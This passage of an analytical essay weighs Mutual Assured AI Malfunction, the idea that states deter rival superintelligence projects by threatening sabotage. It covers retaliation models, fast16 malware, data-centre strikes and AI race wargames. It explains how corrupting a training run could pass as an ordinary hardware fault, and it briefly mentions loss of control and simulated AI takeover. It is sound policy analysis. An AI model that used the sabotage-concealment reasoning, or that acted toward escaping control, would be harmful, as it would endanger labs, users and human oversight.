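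Suppose two states each suffer sabotage that does damage of 2, and each values retaliation at the amount of damage it has suffered. Retaliation has a downside of 3 for the first state, mostly effort and lost trade, and 30 for the second, because its rival might start a war, so neither retaliates. If the next attack does damage of 20, the first state retaliates and the second still does not. An observer could not have predicted this difference from how they responded to the smaller attack.

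China's mild responses to the alleged hacking in 2025 look more like those of the first state. With no known damage to the time signal and no proven backdoor in the chips, China had little reason to use force. North Korea is harder to classify, because it may not have known that anyone was interfering with its missiles. Russia had suffered serious losses and had already retaliated with heavy bombing, so only its decision not to use nuclear weapons needs explaining. It held back partly because it feared the consequences and partly because it had not lost enough to need nuclear weapons.

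China reacted much more strongly to the Soviet threat in 1969 than to the alleged intrusions of 2025. It believed an attack could destroy its nuclear programme and perhaps its government, and it prepared for war even though the Soviet Union was much stronger. An attacker cannot assume that China would show the same restraint as in 2025 if a major AI laboratory were destroyed. China might value the laboratory much less than its nuclear forces, or it might see the attack as the first step towards a war.

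## Could the threat of sabotage deter rival AI projects without causing a war?

The threat of sabotage might slow a rival's AI project, but nobody has shown that it could do so without a serious risk of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for relying on it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and because every state expects this, none should try. Critics have mostly asked whether rivals could see the danger in time and stop it. They have paid less attention to how the sabotaged state would respond, although the risk of war depends on it.

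### Why a rival's lead might be intolerable

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure those rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would take comfort in such a promise from the United States. The leading state might also lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.

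Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether any state would get far enough ahead. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States and think it could probably steal an American model. One reply is that a recursion could turn a short lead into a decisive one. If automated research ran ten times as fast as human research, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress.

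Even a superintelligence might not defeat a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces against a superintelligence. Oscar Delaney agrees in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS. He expects an attempt to disable a whole arsenal to miss some of it, potentially leaving dozens of warheads with which to retaliate.

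If Fearon and Delaney are right, a state could tolerate a rival's lead and would have less reason to attack. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### From espionage to strikes on data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to begin with espionage. If spies found a threatening project, the state would then secretly sabotage it to delay it or make the finished AI worse. An open cyber attack on a data centre or its power supply would be more severe. States would physically strike the data centre only as a last resort, although in dire circumstances they might also threaten targets unrelated to AI.

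Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI projects are vulnerable to all of this. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most labs have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf have since confirmed that such buildings are hard to protect.

The proposal includes several measures to limit escalation. Rivals would discuss the steps of escalation in advance, so that neither mistook a cyber attack on a lab for the start of a general war. They would improve their cyber weapons so that they didn't need to use missiles, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also learn to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, and eventually allow inspections.

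Some of these measures require a state to leave its own projects exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against strengthening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. This advice is hard to follow because a lab that protects itself better against thieves also becomes harder for a foreign government to sabotage. A rival may not be able to tell which the lab intended.

### Prevention instead of punishment

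Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back from a nuclear attack because it expects the victim to destroy its cities in return. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would wreck an AI project before it gave its owner an advantage.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. These include an unmistakable red line (the act that will trigger a response), certainty about who attacked, and weapons that survive a first strike and almost always succeed. In their view, AI sabotage does not clearly meet any of them.

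Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong conditions. They argue that MAIM does not need retaliation, since the saboteur acts before being attacked, or attribution, since the project stops whether or not its owner knows who stopped it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

This reply deals only with the attacker's side. Whether the victim hits back still depends partly on how sure it is of the culprit, as the earlier example of the wrecked enrichment plant showed. The comparison with Iran has also become less reassuring since the 2026 war, which began five months after Hendrycks and Khoja published it.

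Hendrycks and Khoja also want mild sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the sabotage secret. The rival's government will miss the signal if it blames its own engineers for the failed project, but it can retaliate if it knows exactly who was responsible. A private warning might solve this problem by informing the rival's leaders without putting them under public pressure, but they would also learn which project to move or protect.

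### Can a rival see the danger line?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and is hard to detect by satellite. Senior American officials said they were surprised by R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after developing it with far less money and infrastructure than leading American ones.

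Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too fast for a government to confirm it and respond. At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, some at several sites, so a foreign intelligence service has many places to watch. An agent who monitors a lab for signs of danger can also steal its secrets. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to spread false information that makes its programme look less advanced.

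A government might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

A government can attack out of fear even when it knows the alarm is probably false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is secretly starting a recursion. Intelligence agencies would detect a real one 80% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of cases where nothing was happening. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If the government counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100, waiting has an expected loss of about 30. If an attack would certainly work and the rival's retaliation would be a loss of 20, attacking looks better, even though about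 seven in ten attacks would hit a harmless project.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack a data centre even without a deterrence regime. But a regime that encourages states to prepare sabotage also gives them more ways to act on a false alarm. MAIM would reduce mistaken attacks only if talks and inspections improved faster than the means of sabotage.

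It is also unclear when a rival's project becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as one red line, and distinguish it from research in which AI assists people. Labs could move gradually from assisted to autonomous research, and AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering that Rendall and colleagues think an early stage of this process may have begun. An outsider would need to know how much a rival lab's human researchers still contribute, and couldn't learn this by counting the lab's chips.

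David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too short a time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years under most projections, and that states could use inspections to enforce an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line would give more warning, but it would prohibit more of the ordinary research that companies and governments want.

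Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can work without being precise. No rival has shut down the American power grid by cyber attack, although the United States has never said exactly what damage would bring a nuclear reply. This argument has limits, because with AI it may be unclear whether a rival has crossed the line. Everyone would know if the grid had been shut down or if China had invaded Taiwan, an example Abecassis uses in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, even though the United States keeps its response to an invasion ambiguous.

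### Would sabotage stop a determined rival?

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether the attacks would work. The victim could rebuild its data centres or move its work to other sites, and a determined government might put its next project underground. In the invented example above, an attack that works only half the time would leave the attacker worse off than waiting. Retaliation would still do 20 in harm, and the remaining half of the original danger would add 15, for a total of 35, compared with 30 from waiting.

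A stronger objection is that the threat might not deter anyone even if sabotage usually worked. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, that a state that gives up its AI programme bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". The nuclear analogy is most misleading on this point, because a state keeps its cities by not starting a nuclear war, but if it decides not to build superintelligence, it loses the same programme it would lose if it went ahead and its rivals stopped it.

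Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the programme to build it costs 10. If rivals have an 80% chance of stopping the programme, its expected value is 20 − 10 = 10, so the state tries. Sabotage alone would deter the state only if it had more than a 90% chance of working. If the rivals could also impose a penalty of 20 whenever they stopped the programme, its expected value would fall to −6 and the state would give up. The threat would then rely partly on punishment, which makes it more like nuclear deterrence than its defenders say.

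Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. Threats tied to the riskiest methods could push a rival towards safer ones. Protecting its programme would also use up money the rival could have spent on research. A rival that refused to negotiate and kept strengthening its defences would reveal its intentions, which could justify harsher measures.

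These benefits are plausible but fall short of deterrence, because a threat that only slows a determined rival leaves open what happens when the delay ends. Stronger defences are also doubtful evidence of a state's intentions, since a state that wanted only to protect itself from sabotage would strengthen its defences too.

*Refining MAIM* restates such objections as conditions for deterrence. Rivals must clearly communicate a red line that they can monitor and that a state would have to cross to take the unwanted action. They must be able and willing to carry out their threat, and the threatened loss must exceed what the state expects to gain. The state must also respond to incentives. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, though it credits Hendrycks and colleagues with recognising that states will not passively allow a rival's AI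 to advance without limits.

Others see more promise in the idea. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend deterrence alongside cooperation as an alternative to racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Mutual threats of sabotage could slow both sides down. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI treat such threats as one of four possible futures but prefer an internationally agreed halt.

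### What formal models add

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses an equation to explain why the logic of nuclear deterrence may not carry over to an AGI race. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, V the prize if it succeeds, D the damage if it fails, and I the cost of attacking. A state is indifferent between striking and waiting when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

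If a strike has a 90% chance of success, and the attacker loses 5 by launching it and another 1,000 if it fails, the prize must exceed about 117 to justify the strike. If the loss from failure is 2,000, the prize must exceed about 228. The prospect of a worse nuclear war therefore makes each side more cautious.

In the model's AGI race, the prospect of a worse disaster gives states no more reason to wait. Waiting does not make a catastrophe any less likely, because a rival may cause one anyway, so the damage counts equally against racing and waiting. The model also assumes that the loser has no credible second strike. MAIM could provide some of the missing restraint, but only if rivals could stop the leader before it deployed its system.

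*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) presents a different model, in which the main problem is the leader's intentions. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its rivals could no longer resist. It tries to signal that it would not use this advantage to violate State B's sovereignty. State B sees the signal but does not know A's real intentions, and must choose between starting a preventive conflict and letting A gain the advantage.

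A signal can reassure B only if a state planning domination would be less willing to send it. Opening a lab to foreign inspectors might qualify, since a government with something to hide would risk exposure, but a speech about peaceful intentions would not. MAIM's defenders think assurances alone are worthless, so this approach depends on governments finding signals that are hard to fake.

Models also differ on whether the race is unavoidable. A RAND model treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. It suggests that states will keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, looks for conditions in which self-interest alone would lead states to accept a moratorium. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path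 to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses a series of games between the United States and China and finds that cooperation can become possible when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

The threat of sabotage matters less if Roussel and Root are right, because a government that fears its own AI has a reason to slow down even if nobody threatens it. It matters more if leaders think they can control the technology and fear only their rival.

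### Would the victim hit back?

Whether the threat of sabotage leads to war depends largely on how the target is expected to respond, and writers on MAIM make very different assumptions about this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States prepare to retaliate for attacks on its AI industry. A detailed, mostly classified policy would guide officials, while a shorter, deliberately vaguer public statement would warn adversaries to expect responses such as economic sanctions.

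| Work | Expected reply to an attack on an AI project |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Mostly left open, though prior discussion of the steps should prevent an overreaction |
| Wildeford and Delaney | Possibly severe enough to deter the saboteur, even nuclear |
| Arnold | Retaliation and escalation, especially after a mistaken attack |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | A risk of military escalation, most dangerous if only missiles would work |
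| *AI Security Priorities* | Sanctions and diplomatic penalties promised in advance |
| *Demonstrating Restraint* | None modelled, since the game ends when the rival attacks |

*AI Security Priorities* and MAIM would work against each other, because a policy that makes sabotage less likely also removes the threat that MAIM depends on. In the earlier example, a government attacked after an uncertain alarm because it expected to lose only 20 from retaliation. If the rival credibly promised retaliation that would raise this loss to 40, the government would wait. That promise would protect a harmless cloud computing project and a real bid for dominance equally well.

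Wildeford and Delaney think fear of retaliation alone could keep the threat of sabotage from being credible. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a cyber attack that did enough damage, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues have to assume that China would fear American dominance more than nuclear war, and that the United States would accept limits on its AI rather than fight.

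Delaney puts the probability that China will expect a dangerous American advantage at about 70%. For deterrence to work, China would then have to choose sabotage, and the United States would have to back down. If each of those later steps were also 70% likely, all three would happen only about a third of the time. The estimates for the two later steps are invented, but they show that a deterrence theory can be likely to fail even when each step seems convincing.

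The leaders who take AI most seriously may also be the most willing to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI sums up the paper's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. This complicates MAIM, because deterrence works better when both governments understand what superintelligence could do, but the same understanding gives each of them a stronger reason to attack.

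Hiding sabotage to avoid retaliation may also cause a larger war later. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hackers had already breached its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, and neither would have much reason to make concessions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that improving defences could leave missile strikes as the only remaining threat, a situation they call dangerously unstable. Better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible, and stronger computer security could block open cyber attacks. In their account, MAIM is safest while AI labs are easy to hack, so it may become more dangerous as AI becomes more valuable and governments protect it better.

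Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest reply is that abandoning MAIM would not remove these dangers. Without an agreed way to slow a rival's project, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn directly to preventive war. This resembles Schram's argument that limited attacks can substitute for larger ones. The reply is persuasive if the alternative to MAIM is a war over superintelligence, but regular sabotage could cause a conflict that would not otherwise have happened if the alternative is a race that stays close or an agreement to slow down.

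### Resilience, inspections and a US–China channel

Two members of the RAND team that criticised MAIM have since helped develop alternatives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

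Resilience is the opposite approach to MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. A state confident that its industry could survive an attack would have less reason to attack first in a crisis, but its rival would find it harder to stop that state from making a real bid for dominance. The choice between the two approaches depends mainly on whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Resilience is safer if other states could catch up or protect themselves, but it might leave them defenceless if they could not.

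Inspections could make either approach safer, but they are harder for AI than for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. The inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI system is dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. With these methods, inspectors could learn where a state is computing more easily than they could learn what it is computing.

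Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and discuss confidence-building measures as another option. These reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting formal limits. The clearest such step so far came on 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November.

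A communication channel between governments could help with some of the mistakes Arnold describes. After an unexplained failure at a data centre, one government could ask the other whether it was responsible before deciding to retaliate. China could explain why it was buying so many chips. A government could also give private notice of a limited attack, as Iran did before its strike on Al Udeid in 2025.

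But a saboteur can deny an attack, and a government racing in secret can claim that its new computers run a shopping website. The channel would help most when both sides wanted to avoid a war and had misunderstood each other. It would help much less if one of them really was trying to build superintelligence first, because its rival would have little reason to believe what it said.

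## Which lessons from past sabotage apply to AI, and which do not?

The lesson that applies best to AI is that victims seldom retaliate for damage they mistake for an ordinary fault. Developers train a large AI model by running one computation on thousands of chips, often for months, and parts fail so often that a careful saboteur could make an attack look like an accident. The silence of earlier victims is a less reliable guide. Syria kept quiet about a reactor it was not supposed to have, but training an AI model is legal, and an attack on a data centre could cut off thousands of customers within minutes, which would be hard to hide.

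### Sabotage that stayed hidden for two decades

The closest known precedent for a spoiled training run is fast16, malware that altered the results of engineering simulations. It became public only in April 2026, when Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne described it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, they thought small, systematic errors could slow a research programme or even contribute to catastrophic damage. Symantec's *Fast16*, published a month later, finds that the malware was designed to interfere with simulations of the explosion inside a nuclear weapon.

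The journalist Kim Zetter explains in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that engineers would have seen results suggesting their design had failed when it might have worked. The physicist David Albright told her that the evidence pointed to Iran as the target, though he could not exclude North Korea or Syria. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) writes that the malware was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States.

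A timestamp in the only known copy of the fast16 malware dates it to August 2005. The name first appeared publicly in 2017, in hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen from the NSA. Guerrero-Saade found the malware itself on a public virus-scanning site in 2019, but could not tell what it was for until he and Kamluk used AI to analyse it. Outsiders needed more than twenty years to learn what fast16 did, compared with about three for Stuxnet.

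The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. Albright thinks small distortions would have looked normal to them, while Symantec suggests that an expert could have spotted inconsistencies. The malware worked on up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. One explanation is that the engineers blamed the software, without suspecting sabotage, and went back to the older version, which the saboteurs then targeted too. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal.

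Nobody has publicly identified a victim or measured a delay, although Symantec thinks a delay is likely. There may also have been little to sabotage. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. But Albright thinks computer simulations continued on a much smaller scale, which would have made them more important to Iran and a better target.

Accounts of fast16 also disagree about how far it predated Stuxnet. SentinelOne says it came at least five years earlier, apparently counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Zetter points out that Stuxnet was already in preparation in 2005, and sees the two as parts of one campaign. On her account, Iran's enemies were secretly interfering with its bomb designs and centrifuges in the same few years, so Iran would not have learned of one operation by discovering the other.

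*A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, presents the disclosure of fast16 as a way of advertising American power. That motive is unproven, but the publicity could have that effect. Zetter, who does not share Antiy's suspicion, writes that the news reminds Iranian engineers that nothing in their programme is safe from digital sabotage. An AI lab whose staff have read about fast16 might lose weeks looking for a saboteur behind an ordinary bug.

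Fast16 is good evidence that states can corrupt a rival's calculations for a long time without discovery. It is much weaker evidence of how a victim would respond after finding out. Iran could not have complained about corrupted weapons simulations without admitting that it was running them, but an AI developer could publish its evidence the day it discovered the sabotage.

### Would an AI lab notice, and what would it blame?

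International inspectors could see the damage at Natanz by counting the replaced centrifuges, and a destroyed data centre would be even more obvious. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect saboteurs to prefer letting a training run finish normally and produce a disappointing model. Nobody knows exactly how good a new model should be, so the developer may conclude that its latest idea did not work.

AI labs can check their results more easily than the engineers who simulated a bomb for Iran, which never set off a nuclear explosion to compare with the simulations. A lab can test a model repeatedly during training, compare it with smaller models built the same way, and rerun part of the computation on other machines. These checks should reveal a large loss of quality, but they are less likely to reveal a small one or show what caused it.

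At Natanz in Iran, centrifuges often broke on their own, which made sabotage hard to distinguish from ordinary faults. This lesson also applies to AI, probably with greater force, because faults are very common and occur on a larger scale. Meta reported that while it was training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. It attributed about 78% of these stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Six involved chips that gave wrong answers without reporting an error, which is close to what subtle sabotage would look like.

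### What can a victim replace?

Hidden damage can delay an AI project longer than an explosion, and the loss grows until somebody notices it. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, which a developer can copy. Suppose a lab saves a copy every hour during a 90-day training run. If an explosion destroys its chips on day 80, the lab loses at most an hour of work, plus the time it needs to find other chips. If a saboteur instead corrupts the training on day 20 and the lab finds out on day 80, every copy from the past 60 days is suspect and the lab may have to repeat all that work.

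Once training ends, destroying the data centre does not destroy the model if a copy exists elsewhere. A saboteur who wants to stop a rival from getting the model must act earlier, when it is harder to know how dangerous the project is.

Copying also gives rivals an alternative to sabotage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that America's adversaries might keep pace with an American superintelligence project by stealing its results, because even strict security may not keep out a capable state. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that a thief needs only one copy. A stolen model is useful as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it, whereas a state that steals a centrifuge design must still build and run the machines for years. A state with good access to a rival's lab may therefore prefer to keep stealing, since sabotage could expose its spies and end its access.

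Chips and electrical equipment are much harder to replace than model weights. Iran made its own centrifuges and could install new ones within months, but very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and most of that production is in Taiwan. Large electrical transformers can take two years or more to arrive, so a bombed site like Amazon's in the Gulf could stay offline for a long time even without further fighting.

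Sabotage does more damage when the victim has little spare capacity. Natanz was Iran's main enrichment plant, whereas an American AI developer that lost one data centre could try to rent space in others. A Chinese developer would find this harder because export controls limit China's supply of foreign chips. The same attack could therefore delay a Chinese project for longer than an American one, and give China more reason to retaliate.

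### Private owners, civilian users and foreign hosts

The Iranian government owned Natanz, so the people who saw centrifuges breaking worked for the state that would decide how to respond. Private companies run most leading AI projects. A company may keep quiet about an intrusion to protect its share price or avoid alarming its customers, and its government may not learn of it for weeks. The developer, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer may each hold part of the evidence, and each has a reason to think one of the others is at fault.

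A government can respond officially to sabotage of a private company. The United States imposed new sanctions on North Korea in January 2015 after blaming it for the hack of Sony Pictures, a company with no role in national defence. It would find it hard to do less for an AI developer whose models its armed forces use. But private ownership adds a step that earlier nuclear cases lacked, because the company has to suspect sabotage and report it before the government can act.

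Civilian users make it harder to hide an attack on a data centre. Few Iranians would have known about the broken centrifuges if nobody had published the story. But a data centre may serve banks, hospitals and shops as well as an AI lab, and all of them would notice an outage. If Carson is right that secrecy helps governments resist demands for revenge, governments would lose much of that protection once services stopped. The government could still call the outage an accident, which people would believe more readily after a power failure than after an explosion.

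The mixture of users also gives an attacker more reasons to strike. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that data centres that train or run military AI will become plausible targets, and compares them with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It adds that some attacks may be meant to harm an industry that depends on AI for research, such as materials or biochemistry. The victim of a strike may not know whether the attacker wanted to weaken its army, its economy or its bid for superintelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* warns that strikes on data centres make it harder to distinguish denying a rival an economic advantage from armed conflict.

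*AI Sovereignty* also describes interference that may need no physical damage. Many communities already object to new data centres and to the power and water projects that supply them, and a foreign state could secretly encourage these objections. This would fall outside a definition of sabotage based on damage, but it could delay a project for longer than a short outage would. It would also be hard to prove, because most of the protesters would be sincere.

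Attacks in third countries are less new. Saboteurs damaged Iraq's reactor core in France, and the Mossad pursued Egypt's rocket suppliers in West Germany. But more of an AI programme may be abroad. An American company can own a large data centre in the Gulf, filled with chips made in Taiwan. If a rival bombs it, the host government has lost something on its own territory and may respond for its own reasons, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2026. The attacker might still see a foreign site as a safer target than one in the United States.

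Taiwan is the most dangerous example. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. An attack on chip factories there would threaten the AI industries of several countries, including the attacker's own if it bought the same chips. No earlier nuclear programme depended so heavily on machinery in territory claimed by a rival.

### Two invented attacks on AI projects

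The example of the damaged enrichment plant can be adapted to AI. With the same stakes, including a value of 10 for punishing the guilty state and a loss of 2 from the operation, the government again retaliates only if its confidence is above 68%.

In the first case, a training run produces a much weaker model than its developers expected. Before the investigation, the probability of a fault is 0.9, of sabotage by state A 0.08, and of sabotage by state B 0.02. Investigators then find suspicious code. The probability of finding it is 0.1 if there was a fault, 0.8 if A was responsible and 0.2 if B was, the same values as for the evidence at the enrichment plant. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 0.09, 0.064 and 0.004, which add up to 0.158. Confidence that A was responsible is therefore 0.064 ÷ 0.158, or 0.41, so the government does nothing. Equally strong evidence was enough for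 retaliation at the enrichment plant because an accident was less likely there before the investigation.

Changing one input at a time shows which ones could reverse the decision.

| Change to the example | Confidence in A | Confidence needed | Retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.68 | No |
| State B attacks twice as often | 0.40 | 0.68 | No |
| The evidence is certain to appear if A is guilty | 0.46 | 0.68 | No |
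| Faults are half as common | 0.57 | 0.68 | No |
| Faults are a quarter as common | 0.71 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Faults produce such evidence 2% of the time | 0.74 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Investigators find a second, independent clue of equal strength | 0.84 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Punishing A is worth 30 instead of 10 | 0.41 | 0.38 | Yes |

In AI training, accidental faults matter far more than the other suspect, state B. Doubling state B's attacks prevented retaliation at the enrichment plant, but it makes almost no difference here. As long as most failures are accidents, the main result of Baliga and colleagues, that one aggressive attacker gives cover to the others, is therefore less important for AI training, and their advice to reduce false alarms is more important. A lab would do more to deter sabotage by quickly explaining its ordinary failures than by collecting more intelligence on state B.

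The starting probability of 0.9 for a fault may even be too low. It is reasonable for a strange and costly failure, but no government would suspect sabotage in one out of ten routine stoppages. With a starting probability of 0.99, and A still four times as likely as B to be the saboteur, the same evidence would raise confidence in A to only 6%. But AI tools could help a lab distinguish bugs from tampering, as they helped researchers make sense of fast16 after years of failure.

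Doubt protects a saboteur less when the victim has much more at stake. A government that believes the race will decide its survival might value punishing A at 30. It would then need only 41% confidence to attack, even though the suspect would more likely be innocent than guilty.

In the second case, missiles destroy a data centre and state A admits firing them. The government is practically certain that A is responsible, so the fault rate no longer matters. Retaliating gains 10 and loses 2, a net value of 8, so the government acts. It would hold back only if the loss rose to 10, which depends on what A might do next. A nuclear-armed attacker could easily raise the loss that far. But deaths and public anger after an open strike could also raise the value of retaliating, and nobody can say in advance which would rise more.

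A hidden cyber attack that burns out equipment would fall between these cases. The victim would know at once that it had suffered serious damage but might need weeks to find the culprit, and meanwhile pressure to respond could grow faster than the evidence.

### What people do in AI race games

Since no state is known to have retaliated for the sabotage of a major training run, some researchers have turned to games. The best known is the board game Intelligence Rising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that it takes four to five hours and usually has four teams, representing countries such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, told Axios that his team had tried to make it much shorter, but this did not work.

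In 2024 Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues summarised what facilitators had observed in 43 simulation games over four years. Races between teams tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and cybersecurity was critical to who could develop what. These findings are consistent with the fear that a race invites interference. However, they are recurring patterns in the facilitators' experience and do not measure how often teams sabotaged each other or how often victims retaliated.

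TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose players included former officials, academics and AI researchers. At one point, two teams each believed that reaching AGI first would bring them unimaginable power and riches. A government that believed this would have a very strong motive to stop its rival. However, the players came to believe this in a game about an AI race, whose rules make AI the main source of power. Real leaders also have to think about elections, budgets and wars unrelated to AI.

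RAND has run newer exercises in which participants advise the American president as members of a simulated National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the advice depended on how much time participants thought they had. Those who expected the first state with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This supports the claim that belief in powerful AI makes leaders more willing to act, although an aggressive response need not involve sabotage.

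An event that never happens in a few games may still be likely. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another exercise in the series. If an event never happened in four independent runs, its probability in each future run could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. After 43 runs without the event, that limit would fall to about 7%, but it would apply only to games with similar players and rules.

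The rules and roles of an exercise can also determine its result. One player has described two sessions of an AI Futures Project exercise. In the first, the American president, who was unusually competent and worried about AI, led an international pause, and humans won easily. In the second, China's leader had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. The powers the designers gave each country may explain most of the difference, and the AIs' goals were partly a matter of chance.

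Schneider and colleagues' wargame about nuclear command provided stronger evidence because it was a randomised experiment. Researchers could run a similar experiment for AI, telling some teams that sabotage had certainly ruined their training run and others that it probably had, then comparing how often each group retaliated. The players would still face no real consequences for starting a war.

Written scenarios are even weaker evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* discusses *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that includes plans for military strikes on a rival's data centres and chip factories. Such a story can help officials notice a danger they had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that danger is, because its writers chose what every government would do.

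### Sorting the lessons

| Lesson from earlier cases | Does it apply to AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Victims rarely avenge damage they blame on faults | Yes | Large training runs fail constantly |
| Sabotage delays a determined state without stopping it | Yes, usually | Researchers keep their knowledge and copies of their models |
| Victims often hit softer targets than the one they lost | Yes | The attacker's companies and allies are still exposed |
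| Silence lets both sides avoid a public crisis | Only for hidden damage | Customers notice when a data centre fails |
| The victim can build its own replacements | No, for most states | Few companies make advanced chips |
| Outsiders can measure how a programme responds | Mostly not | AI has no equivalent of an enrichment level |
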